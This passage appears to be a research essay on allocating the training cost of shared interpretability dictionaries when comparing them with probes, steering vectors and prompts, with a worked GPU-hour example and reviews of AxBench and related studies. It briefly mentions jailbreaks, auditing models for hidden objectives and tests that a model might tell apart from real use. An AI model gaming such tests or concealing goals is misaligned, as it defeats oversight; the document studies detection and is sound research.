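# Dividing the cost of shared interpretability tools when comparing them with cheap baselines

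## The question, the basic terms and a running example

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms that people can follow. One of their main tools for language models is the feature dictionary, a trained set of directions in a model's internal activations, each meant to represent one concept. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but researchers can then use it for many safety tasks with little additional compute. For example, they can flag harmful requests or change how a model behaves.

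Most of these tasks also have a cheap baseline, a simpler method that needs no dictionary. A fair test of whether dictionaries are worth having must count the compute used by both methods. The baseline's compute all counts toward the task being compared, but the compute used to train the dictionary doesn't belong to any particular task. Somebody has to decide how much of it to count, and that decision can change which method comes out ahead.

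People outside AI have long faced this problem. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, gives the examples of a reservoir that serves both irrigation and electric power, an airport runway used by aircraft of many sizes, and a lecture tour whose sponsors have to split a single air fare. Young writes that, typically, the charges must add up to exactly the cost and there is "no objective basis at hand" for tying the cost to particular products or services.

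Several rules could fill that gap. Researchers can charge a task only the cost it adds, the dictionary's full cost, or a share proportional to something measurable, such as running time. They can also charge the task its Shapley value, which is the cost it adds averaged over every order in which the tasks could arrive. Or they can leave the cost undivided and judge the programme, meaning the dictionary and all its uses, as one project.

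### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation, written as a vector x with n entries.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The linear probe is the simplest kind: it multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts users send to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a prompt of T tokens, the score of their basic linear probe is

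score = (1/T) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and w is the list of weights. To find w, they collect activations on prompts that already carry a harmful or harmless label and adjust the weights until the scores fit the labels.

Two other baselines are difference-in-means vectors and prompts. A difference-in-means vector is the average of the activations over examples that show a concept minus their average over examples that do not. It gives a single direction for that concept and takes even less work than a probe. A prompt is a written instruction asking a language model to do the task. Prompts take little work to write but can be expensive to run. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second model of similar ability to monitor every interaction could double the cost of serving users.

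A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without any labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f(x), nearly all of which are zero; this is what "sparse" refers to. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few numbers that are left. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical report on a large set of dictionaries that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, the two parts are

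f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary, and the matching entry of f(x) gives the amount of that direction present in x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises each non-zero entry of f(x) by λ. Researchers hope that training a network with these penalties will produce directions that match concepts a person could name. They usually call these directions features, and they often have a language model label each one ("mentions of dogs", say) after showing it passages that do and do not activate the feature.

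Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each token's vector separately. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives, so it describes a step of computation rather than a state. Like the autoencoder, it writes its prediction as a sum of a few directions, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains. This helps analysts trace how features in early layers give rise to features in later ones. If they freeze attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, the direct connection between two transcoder features becomes linear and so much easier to follow.

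It is unclear how much a transcoder adds to what the model already contains. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly released transcoders and found that many of their features closely match single neurons of the original MLP. In late layers, such features account for more than half of the activity. This finding matters for cost as well as interpretation, because the model's own neurons need no additional training run.

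### Paying once and paying per task

A probe learns to detect only what its training labels mark. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a monitor on over a million labelled pieces of conversation, all judged against one policy on cyber misuse. Their probe is a small recurrent network, somewhat more elaborate than a linear probe, and it takes very little compute to run because the monitored model has already computed the activations. With the probe on one additional GPU, the system lost only 0.6% of its output speed at 64 concurrent users. But none of the labels concern, say, sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, so a sycophancy monitor would need new labels and new training. Each further task adds work of this kind, though the amount may be small, since McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues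 (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that as few as 32 examples from a new setting noticeably improved an existing probe.

With dictionaries, by contrast, the main expense comes first. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on ordinary text, without a particular task in mind, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write of the "major up front cost of SAE training". McDougall and colleagues describe good sets of dictionaries as expensive compared with probes or steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. After training, anyone who downloads the files can use them. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses transcoders that other researchers had released for the Qwen-3 models. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of how interpretable sparse autoencoders are, uses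 93 existing ones, partly to avoid the computation needed to train new ones.

Each use of a dictionary also has its own cost, on top of the cost of the dictionary itself. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used ready-made dictionaries for 113 classification tasks. For each task they ran the training examples through the model and the encoder, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and fitted a small classifier to those features alone. This work has to be repeated for every task, and so does the labelling, so in this setting a dictionary saves little or nothing on labelling.

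Steering has a different kind of own cost, which is the work of finding the right feature and a suitable strength for it. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations: h becomes h + α·d, where d is the direction and α is the strength.

Reuse most clearly saves computation when one pass through the dictionary can be used to answer many questions. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of about 65,000 features to look for differences between sets of documents. They recorded once which features were active in each document, and could then use those records to compare feature frequencies between any two sets. In their baselines, a language model read the documents and proposed differences. It had to process the text again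 for each comparison, and the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens.

### Costs, charges and the break-even rule

Let N be the set of all uses of a dictionary, and let S be any subset of N. Let c(S) be the lowest cost of building a dictionary that is good enough for every use in S. Young calls c a joint cost function and sets it to zero when S is empty. The shared cost is c(N), the one-off cost of the dictionary that serves all the uses.

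A charge is the part of the shared cost that a rule assigns to one use. For use i, the dictionary method then costs charge_i + own_i in total. Let baseline_i be what the cheap baseline costs to reach the same performance. The dictionary wins use i only if

charge_i < baseline_i − own_i

The right-hand side is the break-even charge. It depends on the task and the two methods. The rule for dividing the shared cost affects only the left-hand side.

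Charges have budget balance if they add up to exactly c(N). A smaller total leaves out part of the training run, and a larger total counts part of it twice.

Two other quantities help in judging a charge. The stand-alone cost of a use, c({i}), is what it would cost to build the part of the dictionary needed for that use alone. Its incremental cost, c(N) − c(N without i), is the shared cost that would disappear if only that use were dropped. Young illustrates both with figures from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American agency that planned dams in the 1930s for navigation, flood control and electric power. A system for navigation alone would have cost $163.5 million, which is navigation's stand-alone cost. A system for all three purposes cost $412.6 million, and one for just flood control and power $367.4 million, so the incremental cost of navigation was $45.2 million.

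The users of the waterway have a reason to build on their own if they are charged more than the stand-alone cost, and the other purposes subsidise navigation if its charge is below the incremental cost. Likewise, no group of uses should bear more than the cost of building for that group alone. The two tests are equivalent when charges are budget-balanced, because if group S bears at most c(S), the remaining uses must bear at least c(N) − c(S), which is their incremental cost as a group. In game theory, the core is the set of budget-balanced charges that pass these tests for every use and every group.

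Young bases the stand-alone test on consent, because towns and agencies can leave a joint project. That reason doesn't apply to the tasks in a research paper, but the test still has some force there, because a charge above a task's stand-alone cost includes the cost of parts of the dictionary that the task never needed.

### Matching compute

The break-even rule holds performance fixed and compares costs. Experimenters often run a compute-matched comparison instead, in which they give every method the same total compute and compare performance.

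Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) provide a good example in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, although it involves no dictionary. They wanted automated safety tests that a model would find hard to tell apart from real use. In their method, one model acts as the tester, drafts several versions of each move and revises them with feedback from a copy of the model under test. This takes far more compute than an ordinary test, so a direct comparison would not have separated the effect of the method from the effect of the extra compute. They therefore raised the ordinary tester's limit from 30 turns to 235 to make the costs similar. On Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branches of these longer tests beat real transcripts for realism in 18% of pairings, compared with 28% for the new method. The extra turns did bring out more concerning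 behaviour, so each way of using the compute had an advantage.

In that experiment, each method's compute went to its own tests, so there was no shared tool to account for. Now suppose one method uses a shared dictionary and each method gets B GPU-hours for use i. The baseline can use all of B on the task, but the dictionary method has only B − charge_i left for it. We have to settle the charge before we can run the comparison or even describe it properly.

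Comparisons can also disagree because they measure compute in different units. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) showed that the ranking of two models can reverse when the measure of efficiency changes, for instance from number of parameters to speed. In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026), the ranking of training methods depends on whether the budget counts updates, evaluations or elapsed time. On one standard image task, one method makes 100 times as many updates as another for the same number of evaluations. Using a single unit throughout keeps this issue separate from the question of how to divide the shared compute.

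### The running example

The numbers in the following example are invented and given in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The compute needed for real training varies greatly with the size of the model and the dictionary.

A laboratory builds a dictionary in three nested stages. Stage 1 is a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the model and costs 120. Stage 2 adds autoencoders for the other layers and costs 480. Stage 3 adds transcoders and costs 600, which brings the shared cost to 1,200. The stages loosely follow Gemma Scope 2, which includes autoencoders for every layer as well as transcoders. The example assumes that any use that needs a later stage also needs the earlier ones. This is a simplification, since one can train a transcoder without first training an autoencoder.

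The laboratory has four uses in mind. Use A is a monitor that flags harmful requests, and its baseline is a linear probe. Use B steers the model away from sycophancy, and its baseline is a difference-in-means vector. Both uses need only one layer. Use C is an audit of a training dataset for unexpected patterns, and its baseline is a language model prompted to read the data. Jiang and colleagues used a single layer for this kind of work, but the audit in this example is more thorough and needs all the layers. Use D is an audit of the model for hidden objectives, which needs the transcoders as well. Its baseline is a long series of test conversations.

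| Use | Stages needed, with costs | Stand-alone cost | Own cost | Baseline cost | Break-even charge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: harmful-request monitor | 1 (120) | 120 | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| B: steering against sycophancy | 1 (120) | 120 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| C: dataset audit | 1 and 2 (120 + 480) | 600 | 20 | 300 | 280 |
| D: audit for hidden objectives | 1, 2 and 3 (120 + 480 + 600) | 1,200 | 50 | 800 | 750 |

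Because the stages are nested, serving a group costs as much as serving the most demanding use in it. Serving A and B together costs 120, the same as serving either alone. Serving A and C costs 600, and serving any group that includes D costs 1,200. Young's runway example has the same structure. The largest aircraft determines the cost of the runway, and smaller ones can land on it without adding to that cost. At Birmingham airport in 1968–69, a runway fit for a Boeing 707 cost about 1.8 times as much per year as one fit for a Fokker Friendship.

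The baselines are cheap for A and B and expensive for C and D, and there is some reason to expect this pattern. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns. They hold that dictionaries may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for finding new ones. Harmful requests and sycophancy are known targets, so a researcher can collect examples and fit a probe or a vector directly. In the two audits, the researcher is looking for something nobody has yet described. Even so, the gap in row C favors the dictionary, because the baseline there costs 15 times the dictionary method's own cost, well above the two-to-eightfold difference in tokens that Jiang and colleagues measured.

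The example also assumes equal performance, which for use A probably favours the dictionary. Smith and colleagues tested both approaches at detecting harmful intent. Linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data, while probes built on a small number of dictionary features did distinctly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding dictionary features to the ordinary methods across their 113 tasks. A dictionary that performs worse can lose the comparison even at a charge of zero, but the example ignores this possibility to isolate the effect of the charge.

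If the dictionary and the probe perform equally well, a charge of 25 GPU-hours on use A would make the dictionary's total 10 GPU-hours lower than the probe's, and a charge of 45 would make it 10 higher. The result in the other rows also depends on the charge, because every break-even charge in the table is above zero and below the stand-alone cost.

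## What dictionaries cost and what published comparisons have charged for them

The running example assumes 1,200 GPU-hours of shared compute, but the compute needed to train real dictionaries varies widely. A single narrow dictionary can take less than a day on eight chips, while the first of Google's two large public collections used a fifth of the compute that went into GPT-3. Most published comparisons with cheap baselines use dictionaries from such collections, so the people running the comparison don't spend that compute themselves.

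### The parts of the shared cost

To build a dictionary, researchers first run the language model over a large amount of text to generate activations, which they store or pass straight to training. They train the dictionary, usually several times with different settings, and then label its features.

The best-documented case is Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations from 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes at a single point in the network. The team recorded activations at three points in every layer, and those for the two smaller models alone filled about 17 pebibytes, or some 19 million gigabytes. Even so, they calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10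 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Generating them during training makes sense if disks are too small or too slow, or if a team knows in advance exactly which settings it wants.

A rough calculation shows how generation and training compare. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training one takes six. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a dictionary with 131,072 features has about 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 940 million parameters in its encoder and decoder. For 8 billion tokens this gives

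generating activations: 2 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations

training one dictionary: 6 × (0.94 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

A team that wants only one dictionary therefore uses up to three times as much compute to run the language model as to train the dictionary. The ratio is lower for an early layer because the model can stop there. But one run through the text yields activations for all 42 layers, so each further dictionary adds only the compute for its own training. On these figures, one late-layer dictionary takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if produced alone, but adds less than a quarter of that as part of a large collection. So dictionaries in a collection share the compute used to run the model, even before any compute is divided among safety tasks.

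The training step takes a manageable amount of time. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of this width on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Eight billion tokens make about two million batches, so a full run takes roughly 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Training compute grows with the number of features and the number of tokens. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope have about a million features and saw 16 billion tokens, so they took about 16 times as much compute to train as this one. The narrowest have 16,000 features and saw 4 billion tokens, so they should have taken about a sixteenth as much. The 120 GPU-hours for stage 1 of the running example fall well inside that range, although a TPUv3 chip and a modern GPU are not equivalent.

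Researchers also run sweeps, training the same dictionary repeatedly with one setting changed, because nobody knows beforehand which width or sparsity will work best for a task. Gemma Scope's main release contains just over 400 autoencoders if each combination of model, location and width counts once, but more than 2,000 if every sparsity level counts separately. Gemma Scope 2 is more systematic. According to McDougall and colleagues, it has 12 autoencoders (three locations, two widths and two sparsity levels) and eight transcoders for every layer of every model, plus versions of all of these for the chat-tuned model. Four selected layers of each model have more widths and sparsity levels, and some repeat runs from different random starting points. Most users need only one or two of these dictionaries, but they benefit from being able to choose.

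Some dictionaries are also used to train others. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries that span several layers at once. In a naive implementation, the compute needed grows with the square of the number of layers, but their more efficient code made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They saved more time by starting each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones they had already trained. They made the chat versions similarly, by briefly training existing dictionaries further on conversations. The nested stages of the running example are a simplification, but real collections do have this kind of dependence.

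The last step is labelling, in which a language model writes an explanation of each feature. McDougall and colleagues check each explanation by having a model use it to pick out, from a shuffled list, the passages on which the feature is active. Labelling is cheap with a small model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering and detection methods, lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini, one of the OpenAI models used to write the public labels for Gemma Scope. Assuming 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per label, labels cost about $50 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and about $11,000 for all 30 million features in Gemma Scope's main release. At similar prices, labelling is a minor part of the total cost, and the quality of the labels matters more than their price.

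Lieberum and colleagues report that the whole of Gemma Scope took over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored approximately 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much, and trained over 1 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the first collection. Neither number measures compute, so we can't use them to calculate how many GPU-hours any of the rules would assign to a user of Gemma Scope 2.

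### Training on a tenth of the data

Smith and colleagues suggested in early 2025 that giving up some quality to train with less compute might be worthwhile. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues measured how much quality is lost. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on three language models, using 500 million activations for the reference version and 1%, 5% or 10% of that for the others. They then evaluated the autoencoders with SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

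The smaller training budget hardly affected reconstruction, which is scored 1 if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations deleted. In one configuration for Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.993 after training on 5 million activations and 0.995 after 500 million. In the same configuration, accuracy at detecting known concepts from a single feature was 75.6% with the small budget and 80.5% with the full one, a large enough difference to matter for a safety monitor, though Ghosh and colleagues' description of this ability as largely preserved is fair overall.

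On several other tests, more training data did not steadily improve results. Explanations written by a language model were sometimes more accurate for features trained on less data. Results for removing a spurious correlation, or for changing one attribute while leaving others alone, rose and fell as the amount of data increased. Results for suppressing a model's knowledge of a topic varied most, and depended on the autoencoder's type and sparsity as well as on the data.

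The choice of activations for the small sample also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activations as far apart as possible. The second method produced features that were easier to explain in 79% of matched comparisons, but it reconstructed activations less well, probably because it selects more of the unusually large ones. A laboratory that trains a dictionary on a small sample chosen for one use may therefore make it worse for another.

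The individual features were much less stable than the benchmark scores. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature in a small-budget dictionary with one in the reference dictionary, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Each time, they chose the pairs that made the directions as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as recovered only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7 (1 means identical directions). The table shows the share of features recovered for Gemma 2 2B, for two designs that differ in how they set small values to zero.

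| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 million (1%) | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million (5%) | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million (10%) | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The figures are far higher under a looser test, which only requires the two procedures to agree on a partner. BatchTopK reaches 67% even at the smallest budget. But partners can have little in common. One pair consisted of a feature for medical topics such as cancer and a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

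Ghosh and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a theorem. A run on less data will approach the same features as the full run if both have the same objective, if there is enough data to estimate that objective well, if training finds the best solution, and if only one set of features achieves it. The last condition is the doubtful one, since different sets of directions may reconstruct the activations about equally well. They cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. So some of the mismatch in the table would probably remain even with the full 500 million activations.

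This affects c(S), the lowest cost of a dictionary good enough for every use in S. Uses differ in how good a dictionary they need. In the running example, the harmful-request monitor needs only some combination of features that separates harmful from harmless requests, and a dictionary trained on a tenth of the data might provide it. The audit for hidden objectives needs more, because an auditor who reports that a particular feature reveals a hidden goal will want to know that the feature is not an accident of the training run. So the monitor's stand-alone cost could be well below 120 GPU-hours, while the cost of a dictionary for all four uses stayed the same.

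It is less clear how much compute a team would save. Ghosh and colleagues generated the full stream of activations and discarded most of it, so they still ran the language model on all the text, which often takes more compute than training a single dictionary. Avoiding that would mean running the model on less text, and 5 million consecutive tokens are less varied than 5 million picked at random from 500 million. Their "full data" budget is also only an eighth of the smallest one in Gemma Scope, so even their reference dictionary took fairly little compute.

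### AxBench: 500 concepts and less than a cent per concept

AxBench is the best-known comparison of dictionaries with cheap baselines, and one of the few that includes a price. Wu and colleagues tested methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the public labels of Gemma Scope features, so each had at least one feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, the methods that learn from examples received 144 short texts, half of which expressed the concept.

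In the detection test, a method scores texts for the presence of a concept. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for each of three qualities: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

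| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with the 144 texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

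Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, a method that learns one direction per concept and trains it for detection and steering at the same time.

The last two rows matter most for cost. Choosing a feature by its label needs no new examples, so this is where a dictionary saves the most work, but detection was poor. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose the feature, detection improved to 0.917, close to the probe and about level with a classifier that only counts words. But the dictionary method then needs the same 144 texts as the probe. It avoids only the step of fitting the probe's weights, which takes almost no compute, so the break-even charge is close to zero.

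Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised methods perform better than sparse autoencoders "at a lower cost." They report that ReFT-r1 costs about $0.008 per concept with 144 training examples. They also report that generating an example costs less than $0.00006, or less than $0.0086 for 144. The close match suggests that the $0.008 covers only text generation and leaves out the GPU time needed to train the direction. The baselines also have a small shared cost, because all 500 concepts in the training set use the same pool of 216 negative examples. With 72 positive examples for each concept, the set has 36,216 texts.

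Adding the GPU time would probably not overturn the conclusion. Wu and colleagues also made training sets for nearly 16,000 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, which is about the number of features in a narrow Gemma Scope dictionary. At 144 texts per concept and about 79 tokens per text, the model must process about 180 million tokens. Difference-in-means needs one pass over these tokens and ReFT-r1 needs several, while the dictionary of the same size was trained on 4 billion tokens. The conclusion is therefore plausible for a laboratory that would have to train the dictionary itself. It doesn't hold for someone who downloads a dictionary and picks features by their labels, since that person spends almost nothing and the supervised methods still need training examples.

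The scores in the table come from the second situation. Wu and colleagues used ready-made Gemma Scope dictionaries and counted no training cost for them, yet the dictionaries still scored below the baselines. No rule for dividing the shared cost could reverse that result, because the dictionaries' share can't be less than zero.

A better dictionary or better labels might reverse this result. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to the public labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. They also note that dictionaries have an advantage their test cannot capture, because supervised methods work only for concepts that somebody has thought of in advance.

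### The rebuttal and the price of better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen followed up the point about labels in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to label features. They treated a feature as predicting a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active passed a threshold, and scored how well these predictions agreed with the actual tags. After dropping rare tags and features with little expected effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag and steered Gemma 2 9B with them.

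On several forums, steering scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA and far above what they had reported for dictionaries, but still below prompting. A random sample of features with the old public labels did about as badly as before, which supports the view that the choice and labelling of features had been limiting the method's performance.

The improvement is real, but it comes from a somewhat different test. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for a feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the features and kept those that matched some popular tag especially well. Their result shows that a dictionary contains features that steer effectively, but a researcher who wants to reduce sycophancy needs one particular feature, which may not be among them. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench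 concepts and the new tags are simpler. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have too.

The better scores also took more work per feature. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions, which makes 400 answers per feature, compared with 140 in AxBench. This raises the own cost. The labels were free because forum users had already written them, but a safety team would seldom find a ready-tagged collection of texts about a topic like deception. Jørgensen and Hansen give no separate figure for labelling, but they report that the entire experiment, including steering, runs within 24 hours on a single H100 node for most forums. A node can hold one GPU or several, so the exact number of GPU-hours is unclear. The reported time excludes training the dictionaries, which again came from Gemma Scope.

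Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature's effect matches its label.

### Detection when the dictionary is free

Steering results have changed since early 2025, but the findings of the two main detection studies from that time still hold. Both studies counted costs in the way most favorable to the dictionary.

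Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner with five ordinary ways to train a classifier on activations would get better test scores by adding classifiers built on dictionary features to the options. For each dataset, the practitioner uses whichever option does best on validation data. This measures the benefit of a dictionary to someone who already has it and can ignore it when it doesn't help. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked a dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly.

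Kantamneni and colleagues expected the dictionary to help more when data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%. The selection procedure chose dictionary classifiers more often, for up to 40 datasets, but the average score did not improve. In two other conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one dictionary classifier directly with logistic regression, a linear probe. The dictionary classifier had no advantage when they flipped up to half the training labels, and it did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

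These classifiers used dictionaries with up to a million features, among the most expensive in Gemma Scope. The score counts only accuracy, so the dictionaries' cost doesn't affect the result. If any of that cost had been charged, the dictionaries would have had to improve accuracy enough to justify it, and here they didn't improve it at all.

Smith and colleagues suspected that Gemma Scope had missed concepts specific to conversations, so they trained its dictionaries further on chat data before testing them on harmful requests. The extra training brought the best single feature closer to the linear probe's performance, and classifiers with five or more features nearly matched the probe. But a gap remained on jailbreaks that were absent from the training data, where Smith and colleagues had expected the dictionary to have an advantage. The extra training is also hard to classify, because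 it belongs to the monitor's own cost if only the monitor benefits, but to the shared cost if other uses of the chat model benefit too.

The baseline, a linear probe, may also have performed well partly because of the dictionary. While building the test, Smith and colleagues used dictionary features to look for accidental differences between the harmful and the harmless prompts. They found several in the formatting, such as text ending in brackets, and removed them before training any of the classifiers. They acknowledge that this slightly favours the probe, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting and failed on new data. They think they could have found the problem without a dictionary, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find such problems with simpler methods. Even so, a strict comparison would have counted the dictionary among the resources used for the probe.

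Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the post, thought that detecting harmful requests was not a fair test. Marks argued that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into concepts people understand might not give better classifiers than a probe trained on the raw activations. Marks saw the main promise of interpretability in cases where nobody can collect data that isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, it may be hard to find data that distinguish a model that gives the answer it represents as correct from one that gives the answer its user thinks is correct. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

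This disagreement is largely about baseline cost. If suitable labels are cheap to collect, as they are for harmful requests, the baseline is cheap and the break-even charge for a dictionary is small. If labels are very expensive, the break-even charge is large, and a dictionary could be worthwhile even if most of its cost were charged to one use. Neither study tested a task with such expensive labels.

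Because of their results, Smith and colleagues gave dictionary research a lower priority, at least for a while, but did not abandon it. They expected dictionaries to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and saw promise in Matryoshka autoencoders, a new design that seemed to fix some known flaws. By the end of 2025, McDougall and colleagues had used that design throughout Gemma Scope 2. Their paper lists the comparison of dictionaries with simple baselines on practical tasks as an open question.

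### Who charged what

None of these comparisons adds any part of the dictionary's training cost to a task. They differ in which other costs they report.

| Comparison | Dictionaries used | Costs reported | Charge for training the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma Scope | About $0.008 per concept for ReFT-r1 | Zero in the scores; the text says supervised methods cost less |
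| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma Scope | Up to 24 hours on one H100 node for most forums | Zero |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 | None in the comparison, which ranks methods by accuracy | Zero |
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma Scope, with further training on chat data | None in the comparison; the text mentions the up-front cost | Zero |

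A charge of zero reasonably describes these researchers' own position, because they got most of their dictionaries for free. Smith and colleagues are a partial exception, since their group at Google DeepMind had built Gemma Scope. But readers may take the results as evidence about whether dictionaries are worth building, and for that purpose zero is the assumption most generous to dictionaries.

Leaving out the dictionary's cost strengthens the negative results, because the dictionary methods fall short even with that advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is more sensitive to the omission. They show a dictionary approaching LoRA's performance, and a reader who had to pay for the dictionary might reasonably prefer LoRA, which doesn't need one.

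The charge for a dictionary matters most when the dictionary method beats its baseline. Jiang and colleagues report one of the clearest savings in the literature: their baselines used two to eight times as many tokens to compare sets of documents. But that ratio covers only running the two methods, unless someone also converts the dictionary's training into tokens. Suppose the dataset audit in the running example had an advantage of this size instead of the fifteenfold one in the table. The audit uses 20 GPU-hours apart from the dictionary, so its baseline would use between 40 and 160, and the break-even charge would drop from 280 GPU-hours to between 20 and 140. The audit could then be charged at most 12% of the 1,200 GPU-hours that the laboratory spent on the dictionary, and less than 2% at the lower end of the range.

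## The two extremes: charging only the added cost or the full cost

Published comparisons treat the dictionary as free, which is reasonable for a researcher who has downloaded one, but a team that must train one for a single task has to pay its full cost. Economists had a similar argument in the 1930s and 1940s about what people should pay for bridges, railways and other works that are expensive to build but cheap to use.

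### Compute that nobody can get back

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Google's spending on compute for Gemma Scope 2 is a sunk cost, because it stays the same whether or not a researcher uses the dictionaries. The best argument for charging only the added cost is that an expense common to both options can't be a reason to prefer one of them.

Ignoring sunk costs also avoids waste. Suppose the dictionary in the running example already exists, and a researcher wants to steer the model away from sycophancy (use B). The dictionary method has an own cost of 10 GPU-hours, and the difference-in-means vector has an own cost of 100. If the researcher adds a charge of 120 for training the dictionary, the dictionary method's total rises to 130, which is more than the vector's 100. Choosing the vector for that reason would waste 90 GPU-hours and recover none of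 the 1,200 already spent on the dictionary. Zero is the only charge that never causes this kind of mistake, whatever the own costs of the two methods.

The argument applies only to training that is already finished. Smith and colleagues trained existing dictionaries further on chat data before testing them, and they could still have avoided using that compute when they made the decision. New models raise the same issue on a larger scale. A dictionary describes the activations of one model, so a laboratory planning its monitoring for a future model will have to do more training.

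### Three meanings of marginal cost

Economists call the cost of one more unit the marginal cost. The term is ambiguous for a shared dictionary, because the cost of one more use depends on what already exists and which other uses the laboratory is considering.

If the dictionary is finished, another use adds nothing to the shared cost. All four uses in the running example then have a marginal cost of zero.

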